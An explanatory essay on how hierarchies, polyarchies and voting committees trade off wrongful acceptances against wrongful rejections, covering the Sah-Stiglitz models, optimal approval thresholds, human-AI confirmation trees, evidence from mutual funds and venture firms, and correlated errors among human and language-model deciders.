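People who propose projects choose which ones to show. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who knows which policies are viable and picks one to put forward, and a responder who can accept it or keep things as they are. Their interests are aligned at the start, in the sense that the responder would approve a policy chosen at random. Trust can still break down, because the responder knows the proposer did not choose at random. The same problem could arise when a firm picks a merger to submit to a regulator. So even when most possible projects are good,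 a decider may have reason not to trust the ones submitted.

A decider can sometimes respond by asking for more options. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, a principal who is fairly sure that three projects exist can refuse to approve anything unless the agent proposes all three, and can then choose the best. These models show that the portfolio can't be treated as fixed under either structure. They have a single approver, though, so they don't show whether hierarchies or polyarchies attract better proposals.

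### Which results still hold

If deciders use the same thresholds in both structures, the polyarchy still accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and the value of projects with split reviews still determines which structure earns more. A designer who can fix everyone's thresholds can therefore use the fixed-error results unchanged. Those results become unreliable when deciders set thresholds to suit their positions, because error rates then depend partly on the structure.

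Once thresholds can change, better portfolios no longer always favour the polyarchy, and a single decider's profit is no longer always midway between the profits of the two structures. In the example with evenly spread noise and equal numbers of good and bad projects, a single decider earns 0.25 per project, while the hierarchy and the polyarchy each earn 0.375.

Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, finds that if an organisation can choose both its size and the number of approvals it requires, the best threshold depends only on its deciders' skill. Thresholds need to vary with the structure only when something prevents the organisation from choosing the best size or approval rule. A two-firm polyarchy and a two-bureau hierarchy are restricted in this way, since each has two deciders and a fixed rule.

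## Can other approval rules reduce both mistakes at once?

Other approval rules can reduce both mistakes at once if the organisation can add deciders as well as change how many of them must approve. Suppose three deciders each independently approve 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and a project goes ahead when at least two approve it. This committee accepts 78.4% of the good projects and 10.4% of the bad ones, so it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single decider.

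The committee does better because a majority vote makes the decision each member is already more likely to make even more likely. If each member approves a project with probability p, at least two of the three approve it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is above p when p is more than one half and below p when p is less than one half. These members approve a good project more than half the time and a bad one less than half the time, so the vote raises the chance of approving a good project and lowers the chance of approving a bad one.

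### The committee model

In the 1988 model of Sah and Stiglitz, a committee of n that requires k approvals accepts a project with a probability equal to the sum, from j = k to j = n, of

C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j deciders out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j of them approve. If k = n, only the last term remains, and it equals pⁿ, the hierarchy's formula. If k = 1, the sum comes to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the polyarchy's.

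Reducing both mistakes requires changing both the committee's size and the number of approvals it requires. Requiring one more approval from the same committee blocks the projects that had exactly enough, both good and bad. Adding a decider without changing the required number makes a difference only to projects that were one approval short, and some of those are good and some bad. A polyarchy of three accepts more projects of both kinds than a single decider, but requiring a second approval then lowers its acceptance of good projects by 18.9 percentage points and of bad ones by 38.4.

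Whether two of three is the right rule depends on the deciders. Three deciders who each approve 30% of good projects and 5% of bad ones would accept only 21.6% of good projects if two had to approve, because each of them rejects most projects. With a fourth such decider and two approvals still required, the committee accepts 34.8% of good projects and 1.4% of bad ones, which again beats a single decider on both counts.

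### How many approvals to require

Sah describes the best rule as the smallest number of approvals at which a project becomes worth accepting on average. Every extra approval is evidence in a project's favour, so a project worth accepting with three approvals is also worth accepting with four.

To find that number, let u = p₁/p₂ and v = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), the weights of evidence in an approval and in a rejection. In the example they are 3.5 and 0.375, as before. A project with j approvals out of n is worth accepting if

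uʲ · vⁿ⁻ʲ > β,

where β is again the ratio of expected losses to expected gains. Solving for j gives

K = (ln β − n · ln v) / ln(u/v),

and the best k is the smallest whole number above K. If K is itself a whole number, K and K + 1 approvals do equally well. If K is negative, the committee should accept everything, and if it is n or more, no project is worth accepting even with every vote.

With three deciders like those in the example, requiring one approval is best when β is between about 0.05 and 0.49, two when it is between 0.49 and 4.6, and three when it is between 4.6 and 43. The top of each range is 9.3 times the bottom, so a rough estimate of β is usually good enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* recommends estimating the odds of good and bad proposals from past cases whose true outcome is known, and measuring the harm of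 both errors in one common unit. But past cases rarely show what a rejected project would have earned.

For the deciders in the example, the formula is approximately K = 0.44n + 0.45 ln β, so committee size and portfolio quality affect K separately. When expected losses are ten times expected gains, K is about one approval higher than when the two are equal, whatever the committee's size. That extra approval matters much more to a small committee than to a large one. A committee of three should require all three approvals instead of two, while a committee of 21 should require 11 instead of 10.

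Majority rule is best in the special case where deciders are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and accepting projects at random would break even. Sah and Stiglitz show that if accepting at random would be profitable and deciders are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, the best rule requires no more than a majority. If accepting at random would lose money and deciders are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, the best rule requires at least a majority. If only one of these conditions is reversed, the best requirement has to be calculated.

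When the two error rates are equal, the best rule also moves closer to a majority as committee members judge more accurately. Suppose expected losses are ten times expected gains and the committee has nine members. If each member judges correctly 60% of the time, the committee should require eight approvals. If each judges correctly 90% of the time, six are enough, because six approvals against three rejections from such accurate judges outweigh the larger expected losses.

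The formula assumes that deciders vote according to their own evidence. Sah and Stiglitz argued that deciders would do this under any rule, as long as each approves more than half of good projects and fewer than half of bad ones. Their proof compares a decider who follows the evidence with one who votes against it. It leaves out a decider who ignores the evidence, as strategic jurors do under a unanimity rule.

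This gap closes when the committee uses the best k. If the others vote honestly, a decider's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 of them have favourable evidence. If this decider's evidence is favourable too, the project has k favourable judgments and is worth accepting. If it is unfavourable, the project has only k − 1 and is not worth accepting. Each decider therefore does best by voting honestly when the others do.

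The twelve jurors of the previous section would make both mistakes less often if conviction required seven votes instead of all twelve. Honest jurors under the seven-vote rule would convict 98% of the guilty and 0.4% of the innocent, while strategic jurors under unanimity would convict 63% of the guilty and 14% of the innocent.

### Could enough deciders make perfect decisions?

*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) proves a theorem about relays that also applies to deciders. One version of its construction treats a whole committee as a single member of a larger committee, then repeats the step. Suppose three committees of three each cast one vote, and both the committees and the larger group decide by majority. Together they accept 88.0% of good projects and 3.0% of bad ones. With 27 deciders the rates are 96.0% and 0.3%, and with 81 they are 99.5% and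 0.002%. Repeating the step further brings both error rates toward zero.

The nesting isn't necessary, as Sah and Stiglitz note. A single committee of nine that requires five approvals accepts 90.1% of good projects and 2.0% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than three committees of three. In a very large committee, about 70% of members approve each good project and about 20% approve each bad one, so requiring any share of approvals between those two figures would separate good projects from bad ones almost perfectly.

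Making a hierarchy or a polyarchy larger does not reduce both mistakes at once. A hierarchy of ten accepts fewer than 3% of good projects, and a polyarchy of ten accepts 89% of bad ones.

Sah thinks the theorem is "not of much organizational use", and his first reason is cost. At equal stakes, with half the projects good, the best committee of three earns 0.34 per project and the best committee of nine earns 0.44. Perfect judgment would earn 0.5, so having more than nine members could add at most 0.06. If each review costs 2% of the gain from a good project, the committee of nine earns less than the committee of three after paying for reviews.

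Sah warns that people may garble what they pass on and may also spread their mistakes to one another by talking. He also stresses delay, since a project may lose its value or change altogether while people are still considering it. Kristensen and Knudsen, in *The Human version of Moore-Shannon's Theorem*, likewise hold that the theorem doesn't apply to human systems in its original form.

Cost and delay limit how many deciders an organisation should use, but adding the first few is still worthwhile. The gains also depend on deciders making independent mistakes, so they shrink if everyone misjudges the same projects.

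### Saving reviews

A committee of n whose members all review at the same time needs n reviews per project. Reviewing in sequence can take fewer, because the process can stop early. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy of two needs 1 + p reviews on average and a polyarchy of two needs 2 − p. The hierarchy therefore uses more reviews on a good project (1.7) than on a bad one (1.2), while the polyarchy uses more on a bad project (1.8) than on a good one (1.3).

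If each of n deciders approves a project with probability p, the average number of reviews per project is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) in a hierarchy and (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p in a polyarchy. A polyarchy never needs more than 1/p reviews per project on average, however large it becomes. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this could favour polyarchies where large organisations are desirable. But the limit on reviews is of little use unless each firm almost never approves a bad project, because a bad project has many chances to be approved in a large polyarchy.

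When reviews cost more, the best hierarchy has fewer levels and the best polyarchy has fewer firms. When the project portfolio is better, the best hierarchy has fewer levels but the best polyarchy has more firms, because extra checks do less good and extra chances at approval do more.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that the delay from sequential review reduces the value of each accepted project in proportion to the number of reviews it had to wait for, as it might in a race for a patent. A committee whose members work simultaneously then loses the least, and a hierarchy loses the most because every project it accepts has passed through every level. An organisation can therefore save reviews or time, but seldom both with the same arrangement.

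### Structures between the extremes

Real organisations mix these forms. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) study the whole range of structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy, with the complicated structures of banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence in mind. They prove how to build the most reliable structure from a given number of fallible people and apply their method to a bank.

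Two simple mixed structures each use four deciders. In the first, two rival firms each require two signatures, and a project rejected by the first firm goes to the second. The other is a chain with two offices at each level, where either junior office can send a project up and either senior office can give final approval. The table compares these structures with a single decider and two committees, using the example's error rates and assuming that half the projects are good, a good one gains 1 and a bad one loses 1. Reviews happen in sequence and stop once the outcome is settled.

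| Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Reviews per project | Profit if reviews are free | Profit if each review costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decider | 70.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Committee, two of three | 78.4% | 10.4% | 2.37 | 0.340 | 0.222 |
| Two firms, two signatures each | 74.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.331 | 0.208 |
| Two levels, two offices each | 82.8% | 13.0% | 2.47 | 0.349 | 0.226 |
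| Committee, two of four | 91.6% | 18.1% | 3.02 | 0.368 | 0.217 |

All four group structures make both mistakes less often than the single decider does, but they still trade one mistake against the other. The firms with two signatures accept the fewest bad projects, and the committee of four accepts the most good ones.

If reviews are free, no arrangement of these four deciders can earn more than the committee of four. The deciders are equally able and err independently, so the number of approvals contains all the evidence their votes can provide, and the best committee uses all of it. This partly explains why simple organisations exist, which puzzled Sah and Stiglitz because a more complex one could do at least as well in any given setting. They guessed that simple ones might cope better with changing conditions. In their own model, though, arranging the same deciders in a more complex way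 can't make them more accurate than a well-chosen simple committee.

A more complex structure can still reduce the number of reviews. When each review costs 5% of the gain from a good project, the structure with two levels of two offices earns the most of any in the table, because it usually decides after two or three reviews.

### Combining people with a machine

The *hybrid confirmation tree* is a mixed structure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. It works like a majority vote among two people and the AI, so at least one person always supports the final answer.

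Suppose each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, independently of one another. The tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people. The tree uses 1.38 people per case on average, and the majority vote uses 2.42.

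If each person is right 70% of the time, the tree does better than both alternatives only when the machine is right between 70% and about 84% of the time. Below that range, three people do better, and above it, the machine alone does better.

The test in *The hybrid confirmation tree* used answers that people and machines had already given in six earlier datasets. In two of them, 157 and 145 dermatologists had each classified images from a set of 100 skin lesions. The others covered 54 videos (half of them deepfakes), 1,000 defendants who might be rearrested, and two sets of 52 and 422 geopolitical forecasting questions. The machines ranged from a regression on a defendant's age and number of earlier crimes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people and placed the machine's answer between theirs.

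The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one set of skin images. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and also did better than majorities of 15 people. The researchers had picked the machine settings that suited the tree best, but the advantage held when they chose settings on some cases and tested them on others.

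The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. These results are good evidence for replacing a three-person vote with the tree, but they don't show that adding people to the machine improves its answers. The reasons to keep people involved are trust, accountability, legal requirements, and the risk that a machine will fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. The results also come from recombining old answers. In a working clinic, a second doctor who saw only disputed cases would know they were disputed, and might judge them differently.

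Most such systems give a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. That choice also affects which mistakes the tree makes. In every dataset, at least one threshold let the tree make fewer mistakes of both kinds than the three-person majority.

If the machine always answers no, the tree becomes a hierarchy, because both people must say yes for a proposal to pass. If it always answers yes, the tree becomes a polyarchy, because a proposal is rejected only if both people say no.

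### Approvals, vetoes and silence

The machine that always says yes acts as a default, the outcome that follows if nobody intervenes. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a hierarchy is equivalent to a rule under which any one decider can veto a project, and every other approval rule can also be restated in terms of objections. A project that needs k approvals out of n fails when n − k + 1 deciders reject it. Requiring two approvals out of three is therefore the same as letting any two objections block a project. A polyarchy of two, where one approval is enough, is the same as letting every project go ahead unless both deciders veto it.

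The twins match only if every decider gives an answer on every project. Suppose instead that each of the two deciders reviews a random half of the projects and says nothing about the rest, with projects still approved or rejected according to the default. The table uses the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Accepted if both always answer | Accepted if each answers half the time |
|---|---|---|
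| Both must approve | 49% of good, 4% of bad | 12% of good, 1% of bad |
| Either can veto | 49% of good, 4% of bad | 72% of good, 36% of bad |
| Either can approve | 91% of good, 36% of bad | 58% of good, 19% of bad |
| Both must veto | 91% of good, 36% of bad | 98% of good, 84% of bad |

The first and second rules would look the same on an organisation chart that shows only who can overrule whom. But when the deciders are often silent, the first lets through 1% of bad projects and the second lets through 36%, as many as a polyarchy whose members always answer. The gap between the two versions of the polyarchy is even wider.

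Reviewers are likely to stay silent when reviewing takes effort. Their silence blocks good projects if projects need approval, and lets bad ones through if projects go ahead unless vetoed. A regulator who may object to a merger before a deadline has the same formal power as one who must sign it, but an overworked regulator will stop far fewer harmful mergers under the first rule.

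## Do real organisations make the predicted mistakes?

In the few settings where researchers can measure both kinds of mistake, looser approval rules are associated with more wrongful acceptances and fewer wrongful rejections. Such settings are rare because researchers need to know which projects an organisation rejected, how those projects would have turned out, and who could approve a project alone. Firms seldom record rejected projects, and organisation charts don't show how many people had to approve a decision.

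Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other securities, are an exception. US funds have to report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which shares a fund passed over and use their later returns to tell whether that was a mistake. Csaszar (2012) used these records in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* for what he describes as the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 model.

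### Purchases by mutual funds

To find out how each fund made decisions, Csaszar read reports by Morningstar, an investment research firm. He classed a fund as decentralised if several managers could each buy shares on their own, and as centralised if several managers had to agree. He put funds with a single manager in a third group. One decentralised fund, for example, had three firms that each picked ten stocks, while a centralised one had a team of seven that vetted every decision. If a report named several managers without saying how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. He and an assistant coded the funds separately and agreed on 96% of them.

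The sample had 609 funds, of which 324 had a single manager, 233 were centralised and only 52 were decentralised. They made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007.

Csaszar assumed that a fund could have bought any share that appeared in its last seven quarterly reports. He counted a share as good if its return over the next quarter was at least the average for that group. Buying a bad share was a wrongful acceptance and failing to buy a good one was a wrongful rejection, with larger gains and losses counting for more. Because funds differ in how many shares they buy and what they choose from, he compared each fund with 100,000 portfolios of the same size, drawn at random from the same group of shares. A score of zero means that a fund's mistakes were as large as those of a typical random portfolio, and 1 means that they were one standard deviation larger.

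| Structure | Shares bought per quarter | Wrongful rejection score | Wrongful acceptance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Single manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The scores fall in the order the model predicts. After allowing for each fund's size, risk and type of investment, the decentralised funds' rejection score was about 0.16 lower than that of the centralised funds, and their acceptance score was about 0.15 higher. Both gaps were statistically significant, but the single-manager funds were not clearly different from the centralised ones. Structure explained only about 1% of the variation in either score. Csaszar estimates that reducing one kind of mistake by 0.15 would raise an annual return from 10% to 11.3%. The funds did not earn this gain, because the other kind of mistake grew by about as much. The two scores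 add up to roughly zero for every structure, so no structure did better than picking shares at random.

The scores compare each fund with random portfolios of the same size, so they leave out the simplest reason why a polyarchy misses fewer good projects, which is that it accepts more projects. If the scores only counted good and bad shares, they would always be equal, because a fund that buys 16 shares and picks one more bad one must miss one more good one. The scores can move in opposite directions only because they weigh each share by its return. The decentralised funds must therefore have bought shares with larger gains and larger losses than the random portfolios did. A colleague's veto may weed out such shares, but managers who prefer volatile shares would produce the same scores under any rule.

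Csaszar argues that a difference in taste is unlikely, because both mistakes cost the fund the same and managers therefore have no reason to prefer one to the other. He adds that most differences between managers should also affect what they sell, but he found no effect of structure on sales, which managers told him were largely automatic. This defence is reasonable, though a taste for volatile shares might mainly affect what managers buy.

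The number of purchases is a more direct test. Csaszar puts the decentralised funds' lead at 30% to 50% after adjustment, but his regression coefficients imply more than 70%. Part of that lead may arise because managers who each fill their own part of a portfolio tend to hold more stocks between them. A purchase by one manager also commits only that manager's part of the money, whereas one approval in a polyarchy commits the organisation to the whole project.

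Funds also choose their structures, and the structures hardly changed during the period, so Csaszar couldn't compare the same managers under two rules. A later study by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia did find a difference in returns. Teams with more egalitarian decision-making earned more and were better at choosing securities, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Csaszar, because equal colleagues may still need one another's consent, which would make their fund centralised in his terms. The higher returns may also arise because good managers prefer to work in egalitarian teams.

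### Do people change their standards?

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of structure from that of talent, because the experimenter decides who works in which structure. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien asked people to accept or reject pictures of a red circle on a line. Whether a picture was good depended on the circle's size and position, according to a formula that participants had to learn from feedback. After 100 practice rounds, they judged 200 more pictures, either alone or in pairs. Accepting a good picture earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting a picture earned nothing.

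The table shows results for people working alone and for pairs who shared their earnings. In some pairs the same person always judged first, and in others the order was random.

| Structure | Who judged first | Good pictures rejected | Bad pictures accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 16.0% | 17.8% | 83.1% |
| Hierarchy of two | Always the same person | 30.0% | 7.7% | 81.4% |
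| Hierarchy of two | Random | 28.9% | 7.8% | 81.6% |
| Polyarchy of two | Always the same person | 6.0% | 36.0% | 78.9% |
| Polyarchy of two | Random | 3.6% | 30.8% | 82.4% |

Every kind of pair made the predicted mistakes, and none made fewer mistakes in total than one person alone. The results are also close to what the fixed-error model implies. If both members of a hierarchy had judged as people did alone, the pair would have rejected 25.8% of good pictures and accepted 5.9% of bad ones. The results hardly changed in a separate version of the polyarchy where only the person who accepted a picture earned or lost the point.

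The participants' thresholds did not detectably shift towards the leniency that Sah and Stiglitz predicted in a hierarchy or the strictness they predicted in a polyarchy. Instead, people with a fixed place in the order seemed to judge less carefully, which Christensen and colleagues interpret as leaving the work to their partner. They call the random order "role ambiguity" and suggest that organisations could use it to discourage this.

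The evidence for this suggestion is mixed. Fixing the order reduced correct decisions from 82.4% to 78.9% in the polyarchy but made almost no difference in the hierarchy. Some of the apparent carelessness may also come from a harder task, because the second member of a hierarchy sees only the bad pictures that the first accepted, and these are the ones most easily mistaken for good. The experiment had only 14 to 17 pairs in each arrangement, and judging circles for points is very different from approving a loan.

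A real case prompted another set of experiments, in which people did adjust their thresholds. Partners at the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson noticed that they often voted against investing in young companies that later succeeded. As Piezunka and Schilke recount in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, the firm changed its rule so that a single yes vote was enough to invest. The partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

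Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments in which business students and working professionals played partners in such a firm and voted on nine startups. The descriptions came from real companies, four of which had grown and five of which had failed. In the first experiment, 140 MBA students voted in teams of three to five. They voted for an average of 2.86 startups when one yes vote was enough and 3.89 when the team needed two. In a second experiment, with 351 participants, the averages were 3.74 with one vote required, 4.22 with two and 4.65 with three.

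This is the shift that Sah and Stiglitz predicted, and the reasoning behind it resembles that of strategic jurors. If one vote is enough, a yes vote matters only when every teammate has voted no, which is a reason to doubt one's own judgment. Piezunka and Schilke tested this explanation by asking some participants to write about being the only person in favour. Those participants then supported 3.45 startups on average, compared with 3.84 for participants who wrote about something else.

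The effect was weaker when teammates talked before voting. It disappeared when participants believed they knew more about a startup than their teammates did. That may help explain why people who judged circles didn't adjust, since they had practised on 100 pictures and may have trusted their own judgement.

These experiments mainly counted yes votes, not mistakes, so they don't show whether adjusting improved the decisions. Among the 50 teams that took part in person, Piezunka and Schilke found no statistically significant difference between the one-vote and two-vote rules in how many startups each team funded (p = 0.09). With so few teams, this is weak evidence that the rules produce the same result, but it suggests that a looser rule may change an organisation's decisions less than the arithmetic implies.

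In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a manager with more checks above should pass more ideas up. According to Christensen and colleagues, a 2014 field study by Reitzig and Maciejovsky found instead that middle managers passed fewer ideas up when the hierarchy around them was steeper. The managers may have feared looking foolish to their superiors, a fear the model leaves out.

### Venture firms where one partner is enough

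Some venture capital firms deliberately use a polyarchy's rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest US firms and received replies from 35. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of those that replied let a single partner, the "champion", approve a deal whatever the others think. Another 30% let a champion go ahead unless a colleague vetoes the deal. Only 20% used a champion rule at the next stage, and the share fell further for mature startups. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the differences come largely from the same firms using different rules at different stages.

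*Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports the firms' own reason, which is that they want to avoid missing the rare startup that earns an enormous return. More than half of the startups that venture firms back fail completely, and a few bring in most of the money. The 2020 version also found that returns were much less lopsided for later investments, where the firms prefer a majority or a consensus.

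A few large gains are not enough to justify a champion rule, because they can favour the hierarchy if deciders recognise the biggest winners most easily. In Malenko and colleagues' model, each partner instead evaluates a different aspect of a startup, such as its team, product or market, and the startup's value is the sum of these aspects and others that nobody can observe. If the aspects follow a bell curve, an outstanding startup is usually very good in several respects. If their distribution has a heavy enough tail, an outstanding startup is usually extraordinary in one respect and mediocre in the rest, so most partners would vote against it, while the one who saw its great strength would vote for it.

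To estimate how much the rule matters, Malenko and colleagues modelled a fund with five partners that makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns at least ten times its cost was 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% with a unanimity rule. These figures come from a model whose assumptions were chosen to resemble venture capital, not from the firms' results. The model also assumes that partners want nearly the same thing. If partners gain personally from favourite deals, a champion rule approves too many poor ones, and a majority rule can be better. Malenko and colleagues suggest this is one reason large companies rarely use champion rules for their own research projects.

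The survey shows what the firms say they do, but not whether this improves their returns. The pattern may have other causes. A seed investment is usually smaller than a later one, so a wrongful acceptance costs less, and a single partner can decide faster than a committee. One of the four researchers advises and has invested in a venture firm that provided some of the data.

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, come closer to testing the rules against results. They obtained the complete records of an American accelerator, a programme that invests in startups and trains their founders. The records cover more than 7,000 applicants over three years, including rejected ones, and more than 18,500 scores from individual judges. This let them work out which startups the firm would have chosen under other rules. Requiring some consensus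 led to better choices on average. Champion rules produced much more variable results and may be better at finding the extreme winners.

The judges disagreed widely. If the firm had relied on the lowest score each applicant received before interviews, roughly as a strict hierarchy would, almost half of the startups it eventually chose might not have reached the first interview. In the first round, judges gave scores 8% to 11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling, and these judges' scores were worse at predicting success. A champion rule allows more of this favouritism, because no colleague has to agree.

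These recalculations use scores that judges gave under the firm's actual rules. If Piezunka and Schilke are right, the same judges would have scored differently under another rule. The records also come from a single firm, and three years may be too short for many extreme winners to emerge.

### Advice on which structure to choose

The experiment with circles gives the best evidence on which structure makes more of each mistake. Differences in talent are unlikely to explain its results, because participants were randomly assigned to structures. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain, since it depends on whether people adjust their thresholds, and findings on that conflict.

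Csaszar also recommends that an organisation let any one decider approve projects if missed opportunities do more harm than bad approvals, as they may for a research laboratory racing to be first. If bad approvals do more harm, as they do for a jury that might convict an innocent person, he recommends requiring everyone to agree. This advice follows from the model, but the funds he studied couldn't test it, because both mistakes cost them the same and no structure had a lower total cost.

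A proper test needs organisations for which one mistake is much worse than the other, and differences in structure that the organisations did not choose. Venture firms meet the first condition but not the second. The accelerator's records partly solve this problem, because Fitzgerald and Ray could apply several rules to the same applicants, but the best rule depends on the goal. Consensus works better for a firm that wants good investments on average. A champion rule may work better for a firm whose profits depend on a few enormous successes, but these are so rare that even a firm with complete records would need many years to learn whether it does.

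## What happens when the deciders make the same mistakes?

When deciders make the same mistakes, each structure loses its main advantage. A hierarchy lets more bad projects through, and a polyarchy rejects more good ones because a second decider is less likely to accept what the first rejected.

The earlier calculations assumed that deciders err independently, but people who read the same reports or trained in the same profession often share blind spots. Suppose ten companies each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good design. If their errors were independent, all ten would reject only about one good design in ten million. Almost every major office-equipment company passed over the photocopier, so they probably misjudged it for similar reasons.

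### Two deciders who tend to agree

Suppose two deciders each approve a certain kind of project with probability p. If they judge independently, both approve it with probability p². Let r be their error correlation on projects of that kind. By the definition of a correlation, the chance that both approve is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

This is the share of projects that a hierarchy of two accepts. A polyarchy's share is the sum of the two individual chances minus the chance that both approve, which is

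2p − p² − r·p(1 − p).

Correlation therefore raises the hierarchy's acceptance rate and lowers the polyarchy's by the same amount, for good and bad projects alike. The table uses the earlier example, in which each decider approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, half the projects are good, and a good project gains 1.

| Error correlation | Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Profit if a bad project loses 1 | Profit if a bad project loses 10 |
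|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hierarchy | 49% | 4% | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 0 | Polyarchy | 91% | 36% | 0.275 | −1.345 |
| 0.5 | Hierarchy | 59.5% | 12% | 0.238 | −0.303 |
| 0.5 | Polyarchy | 80.5% | 28% | 0.263 | −0.998 |
| 1 | Either | 70% | 20% | 0.25 | −0.65 |

When a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, correlated errors help the hierarchy slightly, because the second bureau rejects fewer of the good projects that the first has approved. But when a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, the hierarchy makes a profit only if the error correlation is below about 0.06. An organisation that adds a second signature to prevent very costly mistakes therefore relies heavily on the two signatories making independent errors.

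The two structures' acceptance rates now differ by 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). If r is the same for good and bad projects, correlation narrows the gap in profit but doesn't change which structure earns more. If the deciders share more errors on bad projects than on good ones, the comparison shifts towards the polyarchy, because fewer bad projects get split reviews. If r is 0.2 for good projects and 0.6 for bad ones, the polyarchy in the example does better until expected losses reach about 2.6 times expected gains, up from 1.31 times.

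### A shared part and a private part

To study larger groups, we need a model of why deciders agree. Haifeng Li and Mo Hai borrow one from the study of loans that fail together, in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each decider's doubt about a project is

√ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·E.

S is a shared component, the same for every decider, and E is a private component that differs between deciders. A misleading report that everyone reads would affect S, while one person's careless reading would affect E. S and E each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the share of the variation that the deciders have in common.

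A decider approves the project if the doubt is below Φ⁻¹(p). Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the chance that a bell-curve quantity is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Each decider then approves with probability p whatever ρ is, so we can change the correlation without changing anyone's individual error rate.

The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between the deciders' underlying judgments, while r is the correlation between their yes or no votes. In this model, r is smaller than ρ except at 0 and 1. For deciders who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a vote correlation of about 0.37. Researchers report both kinds, so figures from different papers often can't be compared directly.

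The results for two deciders extend to any number. Given S, each decider independently approves the project with the same probability q, so a hierarchy of n accepts it with probability qⁿ. The value of q varies across projects, but its average is p. The average of qⁿ is greater than pⁿ, because projects that look good to everybody raise the average more than the others lower it. By the same reasoning, a polyarchy of n rejects more projects than it would if errors were independent.

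This effect can be very large in a long chain. If each of five levels independently approved 20% of bad projects, the hierarchy would accept 0.03% of them. With a latent correlation of 0.6, it would accept 3.6%, more than a hundred times as many.

When ρ is 1, the private component disappears and every decider votes the same way. A project gets either no approvals or all of them, so requiring one approval, a majority or unanimity gives the same result.

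### The limit for a very large majority

Shared errors limit how accurate a committee can become, however many members it has. In a very large committee, the private components of members' errors cancel out, so whether the majority is right depends only on the shared component S.

Suppose each member judges a certain kind of project correctly with probability p, which is above one half. Most members are wrong when S is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. As the committee grows, the majority's error rate therefore approaches

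Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For deciders who are 80% accurate, with ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√ρ is about 0.842/0.775 = 1.087, and Φ(−1.087) is about 0.14. One of these deciders alone is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 17% of the time, and a majority of an unlimited number would still be wrong about 14% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong only 10% of the time.

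The limit is about 3% when ρ is 0.2, 9% when it is 0.4 and 19% when it is 0.9. Li and Hai prove that if deciders share errors on both good and bad projects, no rule that uses only their votes can eliminate all error.

### A test with 28 language models

Li and Hai measured these correlations among language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They gave 28 models four tasks with known answers, and each model had to reply "approve" or "reject".

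| Task | Cases | What made a case bad |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim against evidence | 400 | The evidence contradicted the claim |
| Checking a solution to a maths problem | 400 | The solution contained a planted arithmetic error |
| Reviewing a short computer program | 357 | The program contained a planted bug that made it fail a test |
| Judging an answer to a question | 400 | The answer was a common misconception |

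Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the files needed to run them. The other eight were commercial, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model judged every case four times, once with randomness switched off and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Repeated answers from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three such answers barely reduced the loss from mistakes. Checking an AI with its own copies would therefore give little protection, at least on tasks like these.

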